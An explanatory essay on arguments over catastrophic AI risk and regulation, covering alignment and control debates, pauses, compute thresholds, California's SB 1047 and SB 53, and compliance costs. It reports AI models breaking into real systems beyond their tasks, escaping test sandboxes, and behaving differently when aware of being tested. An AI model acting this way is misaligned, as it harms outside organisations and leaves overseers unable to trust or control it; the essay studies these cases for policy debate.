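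The AI Futures Project answers that a concept can be vague at the margins and still useful at the extremes. People can argue over whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but nobody doubts that he was cleverer than a tree shrew. It also sees no reason why human performance should be the upper limit, given that forecasting itself has improved greatly since the 1980s.

Elections depend heavily on chance, so Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about them but wrong about skills that matter more for escaping control, such as hacking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, credits Anthropic's Mythos model with "nation-state-level hacking ability". The comparison with people who use AI also assumes that the AI is on those people's side, which is the point in dispute.

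### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they can't rely on AI remaining weak. They would prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, whatever the systems' goals, while alignment researchers mostly try to ensure that powerful systems have the right goals. Their methods come largely from computer security and safety engineering. Developers can give each system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor the more capable ones and call in a human when something looks wrong.

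The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods will help while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they will work on systems much more capable than their overseers. It compares the problem to espionage. A good password will stop an ordinary criminal, but no intelligence agency relies on computer security alone, because its own staff might be working for the enemy. By the same reasoning, developers of very capable AI would need some assurance about its goals.

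Belrose and Pope think that developers can get that assurance fairly easily. In *AI is easy to control*, they point out that developers can read and change every parameter of a model, whereas parents and teachers have no such access to a child's brain. Training adjusts all those parameters towards the behaviour developers reward. Developers can also run the same model through thousands of situations, reset it and try again. Models should learn human values easily, because their training text is full of them. A secret plan to betray its developers would not help a model with its training tasks, so training should favour simpler models without one. Belrose and Pope base their estimate of roughly 1% on these arguments.

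Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) reject this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that reading a model's billions of numbers is very different from understanding what they do. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while a system is being observed. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans evolved to like sweet food and sex, then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A model could likewise behave well in training and pursue something else once it has more options.

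Recent incidents give this reply some support. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes several break-ins by its Claude models partly to "motivated reasoning" and partly to a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic did not want either trait, but its training had failed to remove them. Still, neither is close to a secret plan to seize power, and Belrose and Pope could reasonably expect developers to remove both with further training.

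### Will failures come gradually enough to correct?

Even if some systems turn out badly, companies may catch them in time. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that organisations try a new system on unimportant work before they trust it with anything consequential. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", the owner would stop using it well before giving it control of a factory. They recognise that a system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception.

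Yudkowsky and Soares object that developers can't run the most important test in advance. They can only experiment on systems too weak to defeat them, and must hope the lessons carry over to systems strong enough to do so. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but the first serious failure here might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Events in 2026 provided evidence for both sides. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It had overlooked another batch and didn't discover the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts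 and found nothing else as serious.

Companies have also responded by changing how they train models. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety. So failures came before any catastrophe and led to corrections. But one failure went unnoticed for seven months at a company that was looking for such problems, and a more capable model might have used that time to hide what it had done or do more damage.

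### What tests of current models show

Tests can measure how often today's models misbehave, but not how often future models will. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. It gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the files and networks the model can reach. The researchers weaken the sandbox and place something useful for the task outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

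A model can reach outside without doing harm, for example by looking around and changing nothing. Misaligned behaviour once it is outside is more worrying, and recent Claude models showed far less of this than earlier ones did.

That improvement is some evidence for Belrose and Pope's view that developers can train bad behaviour away. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also offer some support for Kapoor and Narayanan's view, as they found that simple precautions, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules, reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. These rates come from scenarios that the researchers designed to be tempting, so they probably overstate how often the same models would misbehave in ordinary work. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested shaped the choices of Claude Mythos 5.2, which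 Anthropic released in November 2026, in 43% of the transcripts from a separate audit. Models may therefore behave well in tests partly because they know they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

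Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk after these incidents. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and gave the incidents as the reason. The company kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2.

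METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk from models as of July was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

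The reason for a low rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it has good goals, or because its overseers could stop it, a more capable successor may be safe too. If it is safe because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, the reassurance lasts only until a model can. Someone who expects progress to stall can therefore treat METR's conclusion as good news for the long term, while someone who expects rapid progress can accept it in full and still put the risk over the next decade at 10%. The conclusion also gives Kapoor and Narayanan little reassurance, because they expect capabilities to keep growing and rely on methods of control that METR did not find to be the main source of safety.

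Capabilities may already be growing faster because AI helps to develop AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI had made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as three times as fast. The estimate is uncertain because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR still thought it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

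### How much of the policy dispute is about size?

A higher estimate of the risk justifies paying more to reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that three people put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They agree that a disclosure rule would remove 2% of the risk, a licensing law 10% and a long international pause 30%, after allowing for any new risk each measure creates. The table shows the most that each measure could cost and still be worthwhile, as a share of the loss from the catastrophe.

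| Chance of catastrophe | Disclosure rule | Licensing law | Long pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could consistently support disclosure, incident reporting and safety research, all of which are fairly cheap, and oppose a pause. Even that person shouldn't dismiss the problem, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. At 1%, outside audits and liability rules become easier to justify, and licensing is a reasonable choice if it doesn't slow useful work much. At 10%, someone could support licensing, limits on training and even a pause. A person who opposed all of them at that level would have to think they would fail, backfire or cost an enormous amount.

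People with a low estimate should also be careful about which objections they combine with it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't argue that licensing would add half a percentage point by driving AI development to careless countries, because that would be five times the entire risk they recognise. If misaligned AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then misaligned AI built abroad is unlikely to cause one too. This kind of backfire grows or shrinks with p, so a change in p alone will not decide whether the law helps or harms. Ben would support licensing if he thought the original risk was above 10%, but his reasoning works only if the backfire he fears stays the same size as p rises, which might be true of a danger such as a government abusing its power over AI.

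Differing estimates of the risk explain some policy disagreements much better than others. They explain much of the disagreement between Lorica, who thinks catastrophe is unlikely and would rely on existing law, and the campaigners who want a ban. They explain much less about Belrose, who opposed a pause because she expected it to make AI less safe. Raising her estimate of the risk to 10% would give her more reason to oppose the pause, unless she also changed her mind about its effects.

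## Would regulation reduce the risk, or add to it?

Belrose's case against a pause depends on r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, and b, the new risk that it creates. Nobody can estimate either for "regulation" in general, because both vary with who has to obey a rule, what triggers it and whether research continues in the meantime.

### What regulators don't know

A regulator judging whether a model is safe depends heavily on the company that built it. The company's staff know how the training went and which experiments failed, and they can run tests that outsiders can't. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it had to rely solely on the company's own account. Even full access wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody has a reliable test for misalignment and models can often detect when they are being tested. Governments are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*,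 Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Ball's account of the ban on public access to Fable suggests that a government can also have plenty of power over a company without knowing how to use it.

One remedy is a law requiring AI companies to host "embedded evaluators", independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access. Amodei proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, supports the idea and also thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. He expects bitter disputes over the government's decisions because so little is known about how to assess the risk, but he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh that risk on the public's behalf.

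Another remedy is a rule that needs less judgement. A commenter on *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed that governments would probably regulate AI badly, and favoured an international pause for that reason. Inspectors could find out whether a company was training a large model even if they didn't understand the model. The regulator's ignorance is therefore a stronger objection to licensing, which depends on case-by-case judgements, than to a blunt measure such as a pause, although a pause would cost far more.

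### Choosing a trigger

Companies need to know whether a rule applies to them, so most rules for frontier models have a measurable trigger. Legislators have often chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A company can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it afterwards. California's SB 53, for instance, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

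A fixed threshold covers less and less as AI becomes more efficient. David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on a PhD-level science exam at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

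These are the costs of running a finished model, so they don't directly show how much training computation has fallen. But models that are cheap to run tend to be smaller, and smaller models generally take less computation to train. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with some dangerous skill falls by two-thirds each year. If training such a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today, twice California's threshold, it would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, and the law would no longer cover it.

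A compute threshold still works fairly well on the first company to reach a new capability, which will usually have spent heavily to get there. It works badly on companies that get there a year or two later and spend less. That weakness is tolerable to someone who mainly fears that the most advanced model will escape control, but not to someone who fears criminals getting hold of last year's capabilities.

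The alternatives also have weaknesses. Testing a model's abilities would measure the danger more directly, but a model that recognises the test may hide what it can do. A revenue threshold would be easy to check, but it could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model. Lifland and his colleagues would prefer to cap the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Companies will look for gaps in any of these rules. Belrose predicted in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that laboratories would build models with fewer parameters than the legal limit and use them more efficiently.

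### Open-weight models

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands by restricting models, chips or access, a strategy known as nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable, they write, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

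They also expect the controls to escalate. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop, which few proposals do.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. That may be true of the threat to the leading companies' business, but it offers little reassurance about crime, because a criminal may choose an open-weight model so that he can strip out its safeguards, whatever it costs to run.

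The lag of a few months helps somewhat with misalignment. If a new kind of model deceives its overseers, the leading companies may discover this before anyone publishes a model of the same kind. The followers also learn from the leaders' methods, so slowing the leaders might slow the followers too. But that benefit shrinks if the followers can make their own discoveries, and it disappears if they overtake the leaders.

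### China and the limits of a national rule

A US law would bind US companies, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the United States could slow down alone for up to about a year before losing its lead.

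Whether a year is enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, so he thinks a deal with China is necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

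In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri argues against the opposite conclusion, that a country should drop its safeguards to win. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that national security requires stronger rules. The Hugging Face break-in gives him some support, because an American company's carelessness harmed another company working in the open, and no foreign rival was involved. But Abiri's argument is strongest for rules that cause little delay. It doesn't show that a country could pause for several years without its rivals catching up.

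The United States and China have at least begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

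Nothing announced so far limits what the United States or China may train. A channel for reporting incidents might still be useful, because it would give each government some evidence of the danger from the other's laboratories as well as its own. Enforcing a treaty would be harder. *The Epoch Brief* cites trade data suggesting that smugglers took about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026). A treaty that relied on counting chips would therefore need much better inspection than export controls have had. The newsletter also reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain, which gives Washington something to bargain with.

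### Few companies and some precedents

Supervising AI should be easier than supervising restaurants, for example, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they need enormous data centres that are hard to hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could, with almost no further preparation, require American companies to slow down. The Fable episode makes that claim more believable.

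In *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander argues from other industries that regulators usually prevent the harm they're told to prevent, but also prevent a lot of useful things. American nuclear plants have been safe, but for decades the country built hardly any. Alexander overstates the safety record when he says there has been no major accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in 1975, because a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Still, someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably accept a regulator that blocks useful things along with harmful ones.

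The comparison assumes that regulators can recognise a dangerous product. Unlike a reactor, an AI system may behave differently when it is being inspected. Aviation regulators made flying very safe partly by investigating crashes and changing the rules after each one. That method suits incidents like the break-ins of 2026, which did limited damage and left records, but it wouldn't work if the first accident killed everyone. Aviation also shows the risk of a regulator depending on a company's expertise. The US regulator had delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

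### The 2023 debate about a pause

The obstacles discussed so far could make r small. Backfire is a stronger objection because it could make regulation increase the risk. Many of the best versions of this objection come from a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023. According to Alexander's summary, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help.

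The participants meant different things by a pause. The open letter earlier that year had asked for six months. Many of the participants had signed it, but the organisers could find nobody to defend a six-month pause. Some preferred a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI became dangerous and last almost as long as the lead over less careful rivals. David Manheim wanted a pause until a regulator was in place. Others wanted to stop altogether, perhaps for decades.

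Belrose opposed all of them. She thought that governments would never agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the system for enforcing it might lead to permanent tyranny. She devoted most of her essay to the pause she thought more likely, in which some Western countries stop and other countries carry on.

### Would development move to less careful people?

In Belrose's scenario, the least cautious researchers leave for laboratories in countries without a pause, or work for them remotely. Illegal laboratories rent computers abroad, and governments outside the pause invest heavily to get ahead. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky warned of a similar problem within a single country. He worried that rules that were easy to evade could work like an honour system, so that people concerned about the risk dropped out of AI development while others raced ahead.

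A simple calculation shows how much displacement it would take for a rule to do harm. Suppose that risk is proportional to the amount of frontier work, and that a rule makes the work it covers 20% less risky. A fraction m of the work moves to developers who are twice as dangerous as the original ones were. As a share of the original, total risk is then

(1 − m) × 0.8 + m × 2 = 0.8 + 1.2m

The rule reduces risk as long as m, the share of work that moves, is below about 17%. If the new developers are three times as dangerous, the limit falls to about 9%. The limit is higher for a more effective rule. If the rule halves the risk from the work that stays, and the new developers are twice as dangerous, up to a third of the work could move before the rule increased risk overall.

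Nobody has measured m for AI. The size of data centres should keep it low, since a company can move its headquarters much more easily than its computers. The United States can also restrict chip exports to countries that take in companies avoiding regulation. Work could still shift without anyone moving, if Chinese laboratories carried on while American ones slowed down. For a disclosure rule, m is probably close to zero, because few companies would give up American chips and customers to avoid publishing a report. For a long national pause, it could easily exceed the limit.

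Karnofsky's fear applies better to voluntary restraint than to a binding law. When only the most cautious company slows down, the others gain on it. A law that binds all American companies removes that problem among them, but foreign companies could still gain on them.

### Would a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Researchers call another danger "hardware overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, and when it ends, companies use the better chips all at once, so capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. Belrose thought almost all of the catastrophic risk came from sudden jumps, because developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones but may have no time to correct a system far beyond anything they have seen.

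She assumed that the computing power available for a given price would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, and so would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over twenty years. At that rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, and a one-year pause about 32%. The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a long pause that ends abruptly, but a weak one to a short pause. A regulator could avoid an abrupt end by raising the limit in steps, but Belrose thought that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than without a pause, and that politicians were unlikely to manage a careful return.

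Better algorithms may now contribute more to AI progress than better chips. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about six times faster than the cost of computing, which suggests that cheaper chips explain only a small part of the drop. If a pause stops large training runs but lets research continue, better methods will accumulate along with better chips. A pause that also limits research avoids much of this, but it's harder to enforce and may slow safety work.

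Belrose feared for safety work in particular, arguing that alignment researchers learn by experimenting on real models and had made little progress before 2020, when they mostly had theory. The research of 2026 supports her on this point, because nobody could have studied how frontier models break out of sandboxes by experimenting on GPT-4. She also wrote that companies could already align GPT-4 "pretty well" and found it hard to imagine a substantially better-aligned version. The stronger models that followed have broken into other companies' computers, which counts against that part of her case. Access to better models has helped researchers find problems, but so far they have not fixed them all.

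### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or interest group gets its regulator to serve its interests. With AI, the usual fear is that large companies will welcome complicated rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused Anthropic of this. Timothy Noah favours regulation but warns in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

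Companies' positions tend to fit their interests. In July 2026, according to The AI Daily Brief, Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter defending open-source AI, and Anthropic did not sign it. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs open-source models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Both companies may be sincere, but a legislator should want other evidence before taking either one's advice.

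Capture harms competition, but it increases the risk of catastrophe only under certain conditions. A market with three frontier developers might be safer than one with thirty, because inspectors would have fewer companies to watch and each company might feel less pressure to hurry. The danger grows if the remaining companies also write weak rules for themselves, so that the public believes someone is checking the models when nobody is. The White House Accord carries some of this risk because the companies hire their own auditors. In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope raised the separate problem that a few companies with very powerful AI might gain too much power over everyone else, even if the AI did exactly as they asked.

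Concern about regulatory capture changed the choice of policy for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's scenarios. In the comments on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, he said that schemes combining tests with safety measures might exempt the large companies that most needed to stop. A pause appealed to him partly because companies would find a simple rule harder to bend. He also suggested making companies tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret project. Both ideas leave the regulator little discretion, so companies gain less by influencing the regulator.

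### Governments with military aims

Maxwell Tabarrok makes the broadest argument that regulation would backfire, in the essay Kokotajlo was commenting on. He argues that politicians have little reason to care about harm that falls on foreigners or comes after the next election, but strong reasons to build weapons and protect well-organised groups. Governments strictly controlled civilian nuclear technology while racing to build nuclear bombs. He expects them to treat AI the same way, slowing useful products and speeding up the most dangerous ones.

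Maxwell Tabarrok argues that even successful campaigns can go wrong. Environmentalists in the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. He says the law now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects. On AI, he points to a 2023 Senate hearing where senators asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks.

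Kokotajlo replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but favour it because they expect the world without it to be worse, much as a surgeon might operate on a patient who would otherwise die. The comparison supports regulation only if regulation has a decent chance of success. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should be much more afraid of the surgery than someone who puts it at 80%. He thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either because they would lead to totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at aligning AI.

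Another commenter replied to Maxwell Tabarrok that restricting OpenAI and spending heavily on military AI are separate government decisions, so fear of military AI is a poor reason to leave companies alone. Commercial laboratories also do much of the basic research that armies use, so slowing them should slow military progress too. This reply works well against the claim that regulation causes an arms race, but it gives weaker support to proposals for government control of AI development, because those would put the most capable models directly in the hands of officials.

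Events in 2026 give some reason to be cautious about granting governments broad discretion. The US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan see as an example of the control over AI companies that they fear. A power to block unsafe models would need a public standard and a right of appeal, or officials could use it to punish a company for other reasons. Alexander thinks fears of a world dictatorship are silly, because treaties usually fail by achieving too little. Manheim cites the successful ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and notes that no treaty has led to global tyranny. But nobody has had to enforce a treaty against something that might eventually run on a laptop, and Alexander himself doubts that a total stop could last more than a few decades.

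### California's two bills

California provides a rare comparison between a strong bill and a weaker one on the same subject. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
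| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one |
| Duty to prevent disaster | Take reasonable care; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut a model down | None |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

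Some opponents of SB 1047 accepted that AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI argued that regulation should come from the federal government, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic at first objected to the state enforcing detailed safety standards before any harm had happened, because it thought the science was too new to support good ones. It preferred to hold companies responsible if poor precautions led to a disaster. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Other critics worried about the effect on open-weight models, whose developers can't control what others do with them.

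In his veto message, Newsom said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a risky setting, such as one involving critical decisions or sensitive data. He accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

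The first point has held up fairly well, given how quickly small models have improved, although SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The second has not, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had used them for a critical decision. A law based on how customers use a model will not cover misalignment that appears while the developer is still testing the model.

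The same incident exposed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report it because the damage was too small. SB 1047 might have required a report. Its final text covered incidents that raised the risk of serious harm because a model had acted on its own and not at a user's request, even if no disaster had followed. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not raise that risk enough, but its case would have been weaker than under SB 53.

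Opponents' predictions about SB 1047 remain untested. Companies have not left California over SB 53, but it lacks the liability and pre-release duties that opponents said would drive them away. There is also little evidence that SB 53 has made models safer. Anthropic was publishing risk reports before the law took effect, so the law does not fully account for them. SB 53 seems to have a small r and a b close to zero, which helps explain why Ball could oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53.

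### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic offers a clearer example of how little a delay can achieve if research continues. It has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to projects including alignment.

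The AI Futures Project estimates a delay of only two to three days because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods before the training run starts. The run starts late, but the better methods make up most of the lost time. Lifland and his colleagues think their model slightly understates the delay.

Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would extend such waits to 60 or 90 days. Gould and Bostock tested this kind of rule in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

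| Measure | Estimated delay | Delayed event |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining, research continues | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
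| 60–90-day wait (Lifland) | About 3.5–5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply to every new model and slow the research itself. Even so, Gould and Bostock point out that four months is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he needs to stop the car.

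Binding rules could still be useful despite the two-to-three-day figure. The delay has so little effect largely because of what Anthropic chose to stop, and a law could stop something else. A law requiring every company to delay pretraining by six weeks while research continued would probably achieve little, but one limiting research at every company could achieve much more. The figure also leaves out the benefits of whatever Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the model, or the reassigned staff find a serious flaw, the delay will have reduced the risk by more than a few days' postponement would alone.

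One company's choice also can't show how others would respond to a law. Anthropic had slowed down alone before. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signer, Shengjia Zhao, added that the effort must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that companies need predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, and must use the extra time to put serious controls in place.

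The safety benefit of a longer delay is even less certain. In the 2024 exchange, Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) would improve the chances of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Matthew Barnett, who had argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might become permanent, replied that he put the whole risk at not much above 10%. By that estimate, a pause would have to remove nearly all of the risk to have the effect Kokotajlo expected. Barnett was also sceptical of the explanations he had heard for how a pause would make AI safer.

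## What would intervention cost, and when is the cost worth paying?

Even a pause that removed most of the risk could do more harm than good. Intervention makes companies spend money on compliance, keeps some products and competitors off the market, and delays whatever benefits the technology would bring. When a rule binds only a few frontier developers, compliance spending and lost competition are fairly small, so most of the dispute is about the delay.

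### Compliance, competition and lost innovation

In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report every quarter on their training runs and security. It forecast that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most about 15 companies, or some 333 hours each. The policy analyst Will Rinehart forecast up to 1,140 hours per company, after asking AI models to read the rule as a compliance officer would. At $200 an hour, the higher forecast comes to $228,000 per company, or about $3.4 million for all 15. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and $228,000 would add about 0.2% to the cost of a $100 million model.

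Outside audits, tighter security and long safety tests would cost more. *Rules for Robots* (Broughel, 2023), published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that even disclosure rules can burden companies if they bring intrusive audits or force them to reveal secrets. It adds that rules tend to pile up, and that large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

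The best-measured example of that problem is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other tools. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest, including Google and Facebook, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of that change had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

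These results are a poor guide to the effects of a law like SB 53. The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' data, including a student with one app, while SB 53 applies only to companies that train enormous models. Broughel himself suggests a threshold to exempt small businesses. The GDPR is a better guide to laws that cover everyone who builds or uses AI, such as the EU's postponed rules for hiring and credit systems.

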